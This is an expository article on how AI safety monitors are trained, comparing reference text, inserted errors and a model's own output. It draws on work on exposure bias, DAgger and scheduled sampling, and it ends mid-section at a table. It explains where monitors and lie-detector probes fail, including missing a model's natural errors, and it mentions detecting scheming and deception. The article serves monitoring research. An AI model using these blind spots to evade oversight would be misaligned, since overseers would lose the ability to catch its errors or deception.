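# Training safety monitors on reference text or on the model's own output

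## What a monitor reads and where its training text comes from

A safety monitor is a program that flags a language model's errors or unsafe behaviour. Some monitors read the text the model produces, and others read the numbers the model computes while producing it. Most are classifiers trained on examples labelled good or bad. Very often these examples come from sources other than the monitored model, such as summaries by journalists, the same summaries with mistakes edited in, or answers from a different model. In use, though, the monitor has to judge the monitored model's own output. Researchers disagree about how much that difference matters and which monitors fail because of it.

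The disagreement now has practical consequences. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already uses monitors in production that read a model's internal activity, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for such monitors is urgent partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so someone reading its text can catch less. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

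### How a model writes, and how it runs over other people's text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it takes the prefix, meaning everything up to that point including the user's prompt, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule draws one token from those probabilities, the token joins the prefix, and the cycle starts again. With u for the prompt and x₁, x₂, … for the response:

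xₜ ~ p( · | u, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

For *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) had Meta's Llama-2-13b summarize news articles. One article forecast "13 to 19 named storms, including six to nine hurricanes", but the model's summary had "six to 11 hurricanes". The experiment sampled only from the two likeliest tokens at each step, so the wrong number must have begun with one of the model's top two candidates. The 11 then became part of the prefix, and every later token depended on it as well as on the article.

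The same network can also process text it didn't write. In teacher forcing, also called forced decoding, a fixed text supplies each next token, regardless of what the model would have sampled. If Llama is given the article and then a journalist's sentence containing "nine", it computes its probabilities at every position as usual, but they aren't used to choose the next token. Language models get most of their early training this way, on human text, with a penalty of −log p(xₜ | u, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) at each position. This leaves the generator with a mismatch of its own, called exposure bias, because it must later continue prefixes that it wrote itself. Someone building a monitor can use teacher forcing to get the model's internal numbers for any text.

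### Probes, text classifiers and process reward models

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations or hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. The simplest kind uses the hidden state h of one token at one layer and computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w is a list with one weight for each entry of h, b is a single number, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, so that p can be read as the probability that the token belongs to an error. Training adjusts w and b but not the language model. The weights w define one direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it.

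In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) treat this kind of logistic regression on one layer as the baseline. One alternative they study is prompted probing, which adds a description of the monitoring task to the model's prompt before the probe reads its activations. The best probes from CH-Wang and colleagues improved on the baseline by reading a weighted average of all the hidden states in the response so far, h̄ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ, where each weight αᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(q·hⱼ) and q is a vector learned in training. The probe can then use an informative token from several words earlier.

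A text classifier reads only the tokens. It may be a model trained for the job or a general-purpose model prompted for a verdict. The monitored model can also do this work itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Anthropic appends a short instruction after each of Claude's responses and Claude returns a brief safety assessment of the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model's stored computations for that conversation are still in memory.

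A process reward model scores reasoning step by step. Given a mathematics problem and the first k steps of a solution, it outputs a score for step k, usually an estimate of the probability that the step is correct. The training labels come from people who mark each step, or from a program that has a model finish the solution many times from step k and counts how often the final answer is correct. With the second method, the label depends on which model finishes the solution. Since each score depends on all the steps before it, a process reward model trained only on tidy textbook solutions will encounter unfamiliar prefixes as soon as the model it is scoring digresses and corrects itself.

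Companies combine these monitors in layers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a first stage that passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage instead of refusing them, so the first can use little compute and tolerate false alarms. This cut computing overhead by a factor of 5.4 at similar robustness, and adding linear probes to the text classifiers improved performance further. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring, which has activation probes at the bottom layer, a model-based reviewer above them, and an investigative agent above that.

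### Five sources of training text

All of these monitors except the purely prompted ones need labelled text. The five examples below use the hurricane forecast to illustrate where that text might come from, starting with the source farthest from deployment. The wording in the first four is made up, and the fifth is the mistake Llama actually made.

1. References. A journalist summarises the article and gives nine as the upper figure. Such text, which people wrote or approved and which the trainer takes as correct, supplies good examples but no bad ones.
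2. References with inserted errors. An editor changes the journalist's nine to 12. Alternatively, the editor leaves the summary alone and changes the article to say eight, which makes the summary wrong without touching a word of it.
3. Another model's answer. A different model reads the article and reports up to 19 hurricanes, having confused hurricanes with storms. This is a natural error, one that arose in the course of generating, but Llama did not make it.
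4. Elicited text. The trainer tells Llama to summarise the article and get one figure wrong, and Llama gives 15. The monitored model wrote the words, though it made the error on request.
5. Ordinary on-policy text. Llama gets the article and a plain request for a summary, and writes 11.

Text is on-policy if the monitored model generated it and off-policy if it came from any other source. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), which trains models to interpret another model's activations, uses "on-policy" in this sense and argues for training on such text because people will apply the tool to the same kind of text in practice.

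Real datasets don't match the list exactly. To insert errors, CH-Wang and colleagues used hand-edited summaries for their news task, but for dialogue and restaurant descriptions they altered the source and kept the human response. The correct examples in all three sets were also references, so a probe trained on these sets had no sentences written by Llama, right or wrong, in its training data. Their on-policy text was not entirely ordinary either, because they chose the number of worked examples in each prompt to balance faithful and unfaithful responses. The resulting text had errors in 28% of the news summaries, 70% of the dialogue replies and 54% of the restaurant descriptions. Three annotators reviewed every response, with only moderate agreement.

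Training a monitor on off-policy text does no harm if the monitor will be used on off-policy text. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) trains probes to detect spam from a model's activations on emails, and people wrote both the training and test emails. Its on-policy task uses MASK, a benchmark with some prompts that pressure a model to say false things and others that check what it believes. The model's responses to these prompts are elicited text under the definitions above.

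The fifth source is practical for errors in summaries, because a model that makes errors in a quarter of its summaries soon produces as many bad examples as anyone can label. It is less practical for rare misbehaviour. OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, and according to the trade site IT Brief UK, no real session triggered the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming (the sustained, covert pursuit of a goal of the model's own). About 1,000 sessions, fewer than one in ten thousand, triggered the moderate level, and many of those came from staff who were deliberately provoking the system. Even if a handful of positive examples is enough to train a probe, these sessions supplied none at the highest level.

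Waiting longer does not fully solve this, because developers still have to find the rare cases among millions of others, and a monitor is the only practical way to search. Any case the monitor misses is labeled "good" in the next training set. So developers who want examples of sabotage or deception usually write them, take them from another model, or ask the model for them.

### The same tokens give the same activations

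A standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has the same activations when it writes a text as when it processes that text in a forced pass. The activations at a given position are a fixed function of the weights and the tokens up to that position. Sampling a token leaves no extra trace in them, because the random draw happens after the last layer and only the chosen token goes back in. If Llama writes its sentence about 11 hurricanes and a researcher later feeds it the same article, prompt and sentence, the hidden states will match.

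The hidden states from a forced pass and from generation match, at least up to rounding. A forced pass processes all positions at once, while generation processes them one by one, so the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. CH-Wang and colleagues rely on this equivalence when they note that forced decoding can reconstruct the hidden states from the prompt and the response. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had written the on-policy half of their dataset. They also ran the 7-billion and 70-billion versions over the dataset and trained probes on the resulting activations. They found no statistically significant difference in detection.

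However, the whole context has to match, and elicited text most easily breaks this requirement. Suppose a trainer collects the "15 hurricanes" summary under an instruction to make a mistake, then deletes the instruction before computing activations. The hidden states will differ from those that occurred when Llama wrote the sentence. Keeping the instruction preserves the hidden states, but the probe may then learn to detect the instruction instead of the error. Prefill, which is text that a trainer places in the model's turn as if the model had written it, avoids this problem because it gives exactly the activations that the same tokens would have given had the model produced them.

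Reference text and on-policy text differ in which prefixes occur and how often. A journalist and Llama phrase things differently, make different mistakes and continue differently after them. The activations may well encode that a passage is unlike the model's own writing, but any such information comes from the tokens.

It helps to write this down. Let c be a context (a prompt plus a prefix), y its correct label, m(c) the monitor's score and ℓ a penalty for scoring wrongly. The monitor has two expected errors:

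R_train(m) = E[ ℓ(m(c), y) ], with (c, y) drawn from the training distribution P_train

R_deploy(m) = E[ ℓ(m(c), y) ], with (c, y) drawn from the deployment distribution P_deploy

Training pushes down the first, while the people relying on the monitor live with the second. In deployment, users write the prompts and the monitored model draws every token of the response. In training, an editor or another model may have supplied those tokens. If a given context deserves the same label wherever it turns up, the two errors are connected:

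R_deploy(m) = E[ (P_deploy(c) / P_train(c)) · ℓ(m(c), y) ], with (c, y) drawn from P_train

The fraction is large for contexts that are common in deployment and rare in training, and mistakes on those contexts matter most. Where P_train(c) is zero, the fraction is undefined and the monitor has to extrapolate. Extrapolation can still work if one direction w separates good from bad in both kinds of text, because both errors are then small however different the prefixes are.

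The assumption about labels is safe for a wrong number but less safe for a lie, because whether a false statement is dishonest depends on what the model that made it had represented as true. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* deals with this by keeping only samples on which the model knows the correct answer, so that errors made from ignorance are not labeled dishonest.

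### How researchers score a monitor

A monitor outputs a score, and a threshold turns the score into a flag. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 responses, of which 100 are bad:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad responses | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good responses | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of bad responses that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of good responses that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are bad, here 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or 0.71.

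F1 depends heavily on how common the bad cases are. CH-Wang and colleagues include a baseline that labels responses at random, which scores 0.43 on news summaries and 0.79 on dialogue replies. A monitor that flags every response has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of bad responses, which was 70% for dialogue. An F1 of 0.80 would therefore be very good on the news task but barely better than random labeling on the dialogue task.

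When misbehaviour is rare, the false positive rate largely determines what share of alarms are real. If the 100 bad responses were among a million, a monitor with the two rates in the table would still flag 80 of them, but also about 50,000 good ones, so only about one alarm in 600 would be real. Developers therefore often set a low false positive rate and report how much the monitor catches at that rate. Zhang and colleagues found that, at a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. This test measures self-assessment against the other classifier, so it would not count harms that both missed.

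AUROC, often shortened to AUC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two bad responses score 0.9 and 0.4 and three good ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the bad response scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. The share of bad cases does not affect it, which makes it convenient for comparing test sets. But it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises by 0.2 when a monitor moves from reference text to the model's own, the AUROC does not change, while a threshold chosen on the references may start to flag half of all traffic.

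## What exposure bias and scheduled sampling predict for a monitor

Exposure bias arises in text generation because a model is trained on reference prefixes but has to continue its own. Engineers already knew this problem from cars trained to steer by imitating good drivers. Good drivers stay in the middle of the lane, so the recordings rarely show a car near the edge, and a car that drifts there has had little or no training in how to get back.

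Training a monitor on reference text only partly resembles other cases of exposure bias. The proof of the best-known result in the area shows where they differ.

### Imitation on the expert's states and on the learner's own

In a task with T steps, an expert has one right action for every state, and a learner trains on recordings of the expert. The learner picks a wrong action at step t of those recordings with probability εₜ, and ε is the average of εₜ over all T steps. Each step has a penalty between 0 and 1.

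Until its first mistake the learner does what the expert would have done, so it only reaches states that the expert reaches too. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ. From then on the learner may be in a state that no recording covers. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over the possible times of the first mistake gives

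extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σₜ εₜ = T²ε

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take this bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell and point to problems where the cost really does grow that fast. One of these, due to Kääriäinen, has an exact answer. The average number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

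The formula fits a learner that must repeat the previous symbol, out of two possible symbols, and slips with probability ε at each step. If the learner is given its own previous output, one slip makes it repeat the wrong symbol until it slips again. With ε at 1%, it makes about 29 mistakes on average over 100 steps, compared with one if it is always given the correct previous symbol.

Now suppose that ε is the learner's error rate on the states it reaches by itself. Let the learner act for the first t steps and the expert for the rest, and compare this with a run in which the expert takes over one step earlier. The two runs differ in one action, in a state that the learner reached. If learner and expert agree there, the cost is the same. If they disagree, the cost goes up by at most u, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add when the expert handles everything afterwards. It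 takes T such swaps to get from a run by the expert alone to a run by the learner alone, so

extra cost ≤ Σₜ u·εₜ = uTε

If only agreement with the expert counts, u is at most 1 and the total is at most Tε. The total is also of order Tε if the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the run, as driving off a cliff does, u is about T and the bound is again T²ε.

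To get a low error rate on the learner's own states, Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert and train a first learner on the recordings.
2. Let the learner act, and save every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new learner on everything, and return to step 2.

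The rounds are necessary because each new learner behaves differently and so reaches different states. For suitable loss functions, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, one of the learners does nearly as well on its own states as the best fixed learner of its type could do on all the states collected.

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, extra laps by a human expert did not improve the ordinary imitator because the laps were nearly identical. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance and so never demonstrated how to get free.

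A third test, on handwriting, gave a much smaller gain. The program read words letter by letter, using its guess for the previous letter as an extra input. It got 83.6% of letters right after training with correct previous letters, and 85.5% with DAgger. Without the extra input, it got 82%. Most of the input was the image of the current letter, which an earlier mistake can't change.

### Measurements on text generators

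*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) applies the same bounds to language models. The prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and the source of the human text is the expert. The error at each step is the average of log(o/p), where o and p are the probabilities that the expert and the model give to the next token. Total error is Tε if errors don't accumulate and at most T²ε if they do.

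Nobody knows the true probabilities behind human writing, so a version of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia articles served as the expert. The model under test, the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters), continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512. Accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length. When the model always took the most likely token, total error was 61% higher than it would have been without accumulation. The excess was 39% with ordinary sampling and 25% with sampling from flattened probabilities. It was highest, at 70%, with beam search, which tracks several likely continuations at once.

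These figures are far below the worst case of T²ε, which for a 500-token text is 500 times Tε. The measured totals were at most 1.7 times Tε. One weakness of the measurement is that the stand-in expert had also learned only from human text and may have given poor probabilities after GPT-2's more unusual prefixes.

They also found that perplexity, the usual score for a language model on held-out human text, had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on reference prefixes, but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own prefixes. This finding matters more for anyone who tests a monitor on reference text.

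He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the idea more directly in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They gave a 16-layer transformer four kinds of prefix: real Wikipedia text, the model's own text, real text with the words shuffled, and random words. If errors accumulate, the model should write much better after real text than after its own, and the gap should widen as the prefix gets longer.

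Real prefixes improved automatic scores for quality and diversity by 1% or less, and the improvement did not clearly grow as prefixes lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave continuations an average quality score of 3.61 after 60 tokens of real text and 3.59 after 60 tokens of the model's text. The gap was about 3% for consistency with the prefix, but that comparison was a little unfair because the model's prefixes were worse texts to be consistent with.

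Shuffled prefixes did more damage, lowering the overlap with real text by 6% to 10%, but the damage faded as the model wrote on. He et al. call this self-recovery and suggest that it keeps errors from accumulating. In a separate test, they compared a small model's next-word probabilities with those of a larger model that stood in for the true source. The small model was 1% to 3% further off after its own prefixes than after the source's, and almost 90% further off after shuffled ones. So the measure responds to bad prefixes, and the model's own prefixes were not very bad. They acknowledge that their tests are only proxies and that a model that ignored its prefix altogether would pass them.

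The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The study by He and colleagues drew tokens at random and looked at prefixes of up to about 100 tokens. The largest excesses in Arora and colleagues' study come from decoding methods that often get stuck repeating a sentence, in texts about five times as long. Both studies used models that are small by current standards, so their percentages are weak evidence of the size of the effect today.

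Quality can also fall along a text for reasons other than accumulated errors. In *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) fed correct prefixes to translation models during translation. From English to Chinese, this raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, by 1.70 points in the first half of the sentence and 2.64 in the second, so errors did propagate. But the second half was still worse than the first, even with correct prefixes. Models that wrote from right to left also did better on the left half, which they wrote last. In Japanese, the right half was better in both directions. Wu and colleagues attribute this to sentence structure, which makes one end of a sentence easier to predict than the other.

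Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, doubts that exposure bias is a separate problem from poor generalisation. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens that actually came before. Maximising the likelihood of reference text therefore means training on reference prefixes, and a model with enough capacity can match the training distribution that way. If the model writes badly after an unfamiliar prefix, it has failed to generalise, usually by some unstated standard other than likelihood. On this view, the proposed remedies are forms of regularisation, which discourages the model from fitting its training data too closely. Some of them had little effect in Schmidt's own experiments. Mixing a few of the model's own tokens into the training prefixes lowered a language model's loss on new sentences only from 53.01 to 52.90.

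Later theory supports part of this. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the T² growth can be avoided. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the learner can represent the expert exactly, uses the same parameters at every step and trains on log loss, then the learner's extra penalty relative to the expert grows only in proportion to T. If the total penalty for a run is also capped, the extra penalty need not grow with T at all.

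The condition that the learner can represent the expert is essential. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that can't, and compares the trained model with the best one available to the learner. It proves that any method that adds up a loss per token can fall short of that best model by a factor that grows in proportion to sequence length, even if the method queries the expert on the learner's own states.

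Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, show that this can happen with no shift in prefixes. In their example, a rare context appears once in every T texts, but its log loss adds up over all T tokens, so training fits the rare context and gets the common one wrong. For a class of simple linear models, they find an efficient method that reduces the factor to the square root of T. They also prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no efficient method restricted to those models can do better in general. However, they describe the practical importance of exposure bias as debated.

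### Scheduled sampling and its stale targets

If the trouble is that a generator never sees its own prefixes in training, the obvious cure is to show it some. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, do this with a weighted coin. At each position in a training sentence:

1. The model predicts the next token from the prefix so far. The penalty is −log of the probability it gives to the reference token for that position.
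2. The coin decides which token joins the prefix. With probability r it is the reference token, and otherwise it is one drawn from the model's own prediction.
3. The procedure moves on to the next position with the new prefix.

Training starts with r near 1, because an untrained model's tokens are nearly random. Then r falls on a fixed schedule, in a straight line, exponentially or along an S-shaped curve. The method helped win a 2015 competition for writing image captions. The results depend strongly on the task:

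| Tokens in the training prefix | Image captions, BLEU-4 (higher is better) | Speech, frame error rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 28.8 | 46.0% |
| Mixed by schedule | 30.6 | 34.5% |
| The model's own only | 11.2 | 35.8% |

The speech figure for mixed prefixes is from the best of three schedules. Training only on the model's own tokens produced very poor captions but worked well for speech. Bengio and colleagues explain the speech result by noting that neighbouring slices of audio usually have the same label, so a model that is always given the correct previous label learns to rely on it and neglect the audio.

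*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) raises an objection that suggests a second reason. When the coin puts the model's own token into the prefix, the target is still the next word of a reference sentence that the prefix no longer matches.

Two-word phrases are enough to show the effect. Suppose half of all reference phrases are "thank you" and the other half are "good morning". The model draws "thank" for itself, while the reference phrase underneath is equally likely to be either of the two. Half the time the target is "you", and half the time it is "morning". The model can't see which phrase the target comes from, so its best prediction after "thank" is an even split. In general, if the model already gets the first word x₁ in the right proportions, the best prediction for the second word is

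Q(x₂ | x₁) = r · P(x₂ | x₁) + (1 − r) · P(x₂)

where P stands for the reference distribution. With r at one half, the ideal product of this training writes "thank morning" a quarter of the time that it starts with "thank". More data doesn't help, and neither does a bigger model. Statisticians call such a method inconsistent. As r goes to 0, the optimum is a model that ignores the prefix and only knows which words are common at each position.

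Huszár guesses that the captions improved anyway because training stopped long before it reached that optimum. Schmidt's explanation is regularisation, and the original experiment gives it some support. When Bengio and colleagues replaced reference tokens with random words instead of the model's own, BLEU-4 still rose from 28.8 to 29.2, a bit over a fifth of the full gain.

In the speech task, each label belongs to one slice of audio and stays correct whatever the model output before it. DAgger also avoids outdated targets, because the expert gives a new answer for the state the learner has reached. Bengio and colleagues mention earlier work on parsing with a "dynamic oracle", which computes a new target after the parser makes a wrong decision.

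*Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020) keeps the reference prefixes but changes the weight of each token in the training loss. It treats references as off-policy data and gives more weight to reference tokens to which the model assigns high probability. In one test, on writing questions about a passage, BLEU rose from 14.23 to as much as 16.10. The targets stay valid because every prefix still comes from a reference, but for the same reason the model still isn't trained to continue after its own mistakes.

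### What carries over to a monitor

None of these works studies monitors, so applying their results to monitors is an inference. The most important difference is that the T²ε bound in the first proof depends on the learner's mistake changing the states that come next. A passive monitor only reads and records a score, so if it misjudges token 50, the model still generates the same token 51. If the monitor's average error rate is δ on the prefixes that the model actually produces, it gives Tδ wrong verdicts on average over T tokens. This is ordinary distribution shift, in which one wrong verdict doesn't cause the next.

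δ can still be large, because the generator's mistakes change the prefixes even though the monitor's don't. If a model has an independent 1% chance of an error at each token, 0.99¹⁰⁰ or 37% of its prefixes are still error-free after 100 tokens, and 0.7% are after 500. Averaged over all positions in a 500-token response, only about 20% of the prefixes are error-free, but a monitor trained on correct references has seen only error-free prefixes.

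Suppose such a monitor is wrong on 2% of tokens after an error-free prefix and on 10% after a prefix that contains an error. On average, it gives 10 wrong verdicts on 500 tokens of reference text and about 42 on 500 tokens of the model's text. This is a large increase, but the monitor's average error rate never exceeds 10%, however long the response gets.

A general bound separates the two sources of error. Let ε be the monitor's error rate on reference text, and let η be the generator's rate of departure from the reference distribution at each token. By step t, at most a share (t − 1)η of the prefixes have left that distribution. If a given context always deserves the same verdict and the monitor fails on every prefix that has left, then

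wrong verdicts ≤ Tε + Σₜ (t − 1)η ≤ Tε + T²η/2

So a quadratic term can appear for a passive monitor too, but its size depends on the generator's error rate. Improving the monitor's performance on references reduces only the first term. For the same reason, Foster and colleagues' solution doesn't work for a monitor. The shift disappears in their case because a generator that learns the reference distribution perfectly writes reference-like prefixes. Even a monitor that is perfect on references doesn't change what the generator writes, so the shift stays the same size.

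Self-recovery suggests that the second term is far too pessimistic. If a model writes normally again soon after a mistake, an old mistake may not affect a monitor much either. With the same 1% error rate, 82% of positions have no error in the preceding 20 tokens. How much older errors matter depends on the monitor. A classifier that takes only the latest sentence as input can't detect errors in earlier sentences, whereas the best probes from CH-Wang and colleagues average the hidden states of the whole response so far.

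The monitor's purpose also matters. The first error in a response always follows an error-free prefix, so a monitor that only has to catch that error needs to recognise bad tokens after good text. References with inserted errors supply plenty of such cases, although the good text is in an editor's wording rather than the model's. The drift in the 1% example mainly affects monitors that must keep giving verdicts after an error, such as a process reward model that scores a long solution with a false start in it. The translation results suggest caution about blaming drift when a monitor gets worse towards the end of long responses, because the later text may simply be harder to judge.

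All this changes once someone acts on the verdicts. If a system halts a response at the first flagged token, and the monitor has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each token, the system will halt 63% of good 100-token responses. If the system redraws flagged passages instead, the monitor also affects the text it reads later. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong, and the monitor flags 80% of bad steps and 5% of good ones. After redrawing, only about 0.2% of the accepted steps are bad, which is an improvement. But the monitor has already missed each of these errors once, and they remain in the prefix for all its later verdicts. The generator and the monitor together behave like the learner in the first proof, with u as the loss from a missed error. Feedback is strongest when developers train the model on the verdicts, because that changes the model itself.

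Swapping some of the model's own tokens into labelled references to make them more realistic, while keeping the old labels, repeats the flaw Huszár found in scheduled sampling. In the hurricane forecast, a reference has "six to nine hurricanes", and "nine" is labelled correct. If the model's tokens replace "six to" with "at least", the text becomes "at least nine hurricanes", which is false, but "nine" is still labelled correct. The reverse can happen with an inserted error. "Six to 12 hurricanes" is wrong, but "fewer than 12 hurricanes" is true, and the copied label still marks "12" as an error. A monitor trained on enough of these labels will learn to judge the number and ignore the words before it.

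Sampled prefixes therefore need new labels, from a person or from a program that checks the new text against the source. The exception is a label that doesn't depend on the response, as with the slices of audio. For example, a label for whether the user asked for help with a cyberattack stays correct whatever the model replies.

DAgger collects new labels on the model's own prefixes, and it needs many rounds because each retrained learner reaches new states. But retraining a passive monitor doesn't change what the model writes, so one round can sample the right distribution as long as the model and its users stay the same. Further rounds would only add more examples from that distribution.

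## The view that monitors need the model's own text

One round of labels on the model's own output is enough to give a passive monitor the right training distribution, but people who build probes rarely collect these labels. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) describes the standard method, in which an off-the-shelf language model writes the labelled conversations.

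Critics of training monitors on reference text argue that mistakes someone puts into a text on purpose tend to differ from the mistakes a model makes. They also argue that a model's activations may differ depending on whether the model came up with a lie or is only reading it.

### Inserted errors and the errors models make

Summarisation researchers had this problem before probes became common. Around 2020, several groups trained text classifiers to find false statements in summaries, and because labelling real mistakes was expensive, they manufactured them. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared two methods, both of which start from reference summaries:

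- Rules. A program swaps a name, number or pronoun for another, adds a "not", or adds noise such as a doubled word. It knows which words it changed, so the labels are free.
- Paraphrase. A paraphrasing model rewrites the reference, and the program keeps the tenth-best version, on the assumption that lower-ranked versions contain more false information. Anything new in that version counts as an error.

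Goyal and Durrett then sorted real and inserted errors by hand. Some of the real errors came from BART, an early language model, after training on XSum. XSum is a set of BBC articles that uses each article's opening sentence as its reference summary. About 60% of BART's errors on XSum added information that the article didn't contain.

On CNN/DailyMail, where the summaries stay closer to the article, only 14% of model summaries had errors. Most of those garbled an event while shortening or merging sentences. One summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The rules produced this type of error almost entirely by swapping pronouns.

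The table gives the accuracy of several classifiers on real model summaries, weighted so that guessing scores 50%.

| Training data | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Errors inserted by rules (about 50,000 examples) | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Errors inserted by paraphrase (40,000 examples) | 64–72% | 52–54% |
| XSum summaries with human labels (2,000 examples) | 56% at best | 66–79% |

The CNN/DailyMail classifiers scored over 90% on new inserted errors of the kind they had trained on. Anyone who tested them only on inserted errors would have thought they worked very well.

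The labels may explain much of the poor XSum result. Goyal and Durrett cite an earlier estimate that three quarters of XSum's references are noisy or unfactual. Both insertion methods treat every reference as correct, so a large share of the "good" training examples contained unsupported details, as BART's summaries did. A classifier trained on them learns to accept such details.

The 2,000 human-labelled examples came from four summarisation models and the references, so they weren't one model's own text either. Their errors were real, but they came from a different kind of article than those in CNN/DailyMail. Training on them did much worse on that dataset than training on inserted errors from the right kind of article, with 56% against 77%.

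There are better ways to insert errors. In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) removed words from a sentence and had BART fill the gaps without access to the source. The resulting errors are fluent guesses, much like those a model makes when it stops following its source. A program then compared the two versions and labelled the changed words as errors.

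A classifier trained this way found wrong words in the output of two translation models with F1 scores of 0.66 and 0.42. Flagging every word would score about 0.31 and 0.20, based on the shares of wrong words that Zhou and colleagues report, so the method clearly worked on translation. On four XSum summarisers, the classifier scored 0.55 to 0.66, but flagging every word would score 0.55 to 0.69 because so many words were wrong.

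The translation result is also a weaker counterexample than it seems. Zhou and colleagues used BART to insert errors into sentences that one of the two tested models had written, so most of the text around the errors was still that model's own.

### Choosing a lie and reproducing one

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that a model's activations may differ between lying in its own words and processing a pre-written lie, because the model actively chooses to lie in the first case and only reproduces a lie in the second.

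Taken literally, this view can't hold for a standard transformer, because the same tokens after the same context give the same activations, whoever chose them. A weaker version can still hold because a model and an editor rarely choose the same tokens. A model mostly samples tokens to which it gives a high probability, while an editor can also choose ones the model finds unlikely.

The hurricane forecast shows how this could mislead a probe. Suppose that after "six to", Llama gives a probability of 60% to "nine", 30% to "11" and 0.1% to "12" (the numbers are made up). The surprise of a token, −ln p, is then 0.5 for "nine", 1.2 for "11" and 6.9 for "12". In a training set of references with inserted errors, "nine" is labelled correct and "12" is labelled an error. A probe can classify both correctly just by flagging tokens with a surprise above, say, 3. In use, it will then pass "11", the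 mistake Llama actually makes.

Editing the article instead of the summary doesn't solve this. If the article now says eight, the journalist's "nine" becomes the surprising token.

Something similar could happen with lies. If a prompt leads the model towards an honest answer but a pre-written lie follows, the lie conflicts with the model's predictions. This conflict is absent when the prompt leads the model itself to lie. A probe trained only on pre-written lies may therefore learn to detect the conflict instead of the lie. Neither of the experiments below tests this directly, so it is only a possible explanation for their results.

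### Llama's mistakes against edited ones

CH-Wang and colleagues compared natural and inserted errors on their three tasks: news summaries, conversational replies based on a sentence of background knowledge, and restaurant descriptions based on a list of attributes. Llama's mistakes were often small. In a conversation about bowling, it wrote that a "turkey" takes four strikes in a row, but the background sentence said three. When a restaurant's list gave only a name and a high price, it added a riverside location and a neighbouring Indian restaurant.

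The inserted errors came about differently in each task:

- For news, the hand-edited summaries came from an existing set called BUMP.
- For conversations, ChatGPT rewrote the background sentence so that the human reply no longer matched it. People then repaired the attempts that had failed.
- For restaurants, a program picked a random number of attributes, from one to all but one. It then either deleted them or replaced them with attributes from elsewhere in the dataset. People checked that the human description no longer fitted the list.

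Half of the responses in each inserted set had an error. The scores below are F1 for whole responses, from a probe that combines predictions from every layer. The last row is the random baseline, which flags responses at a rate tuned to give the best F1.

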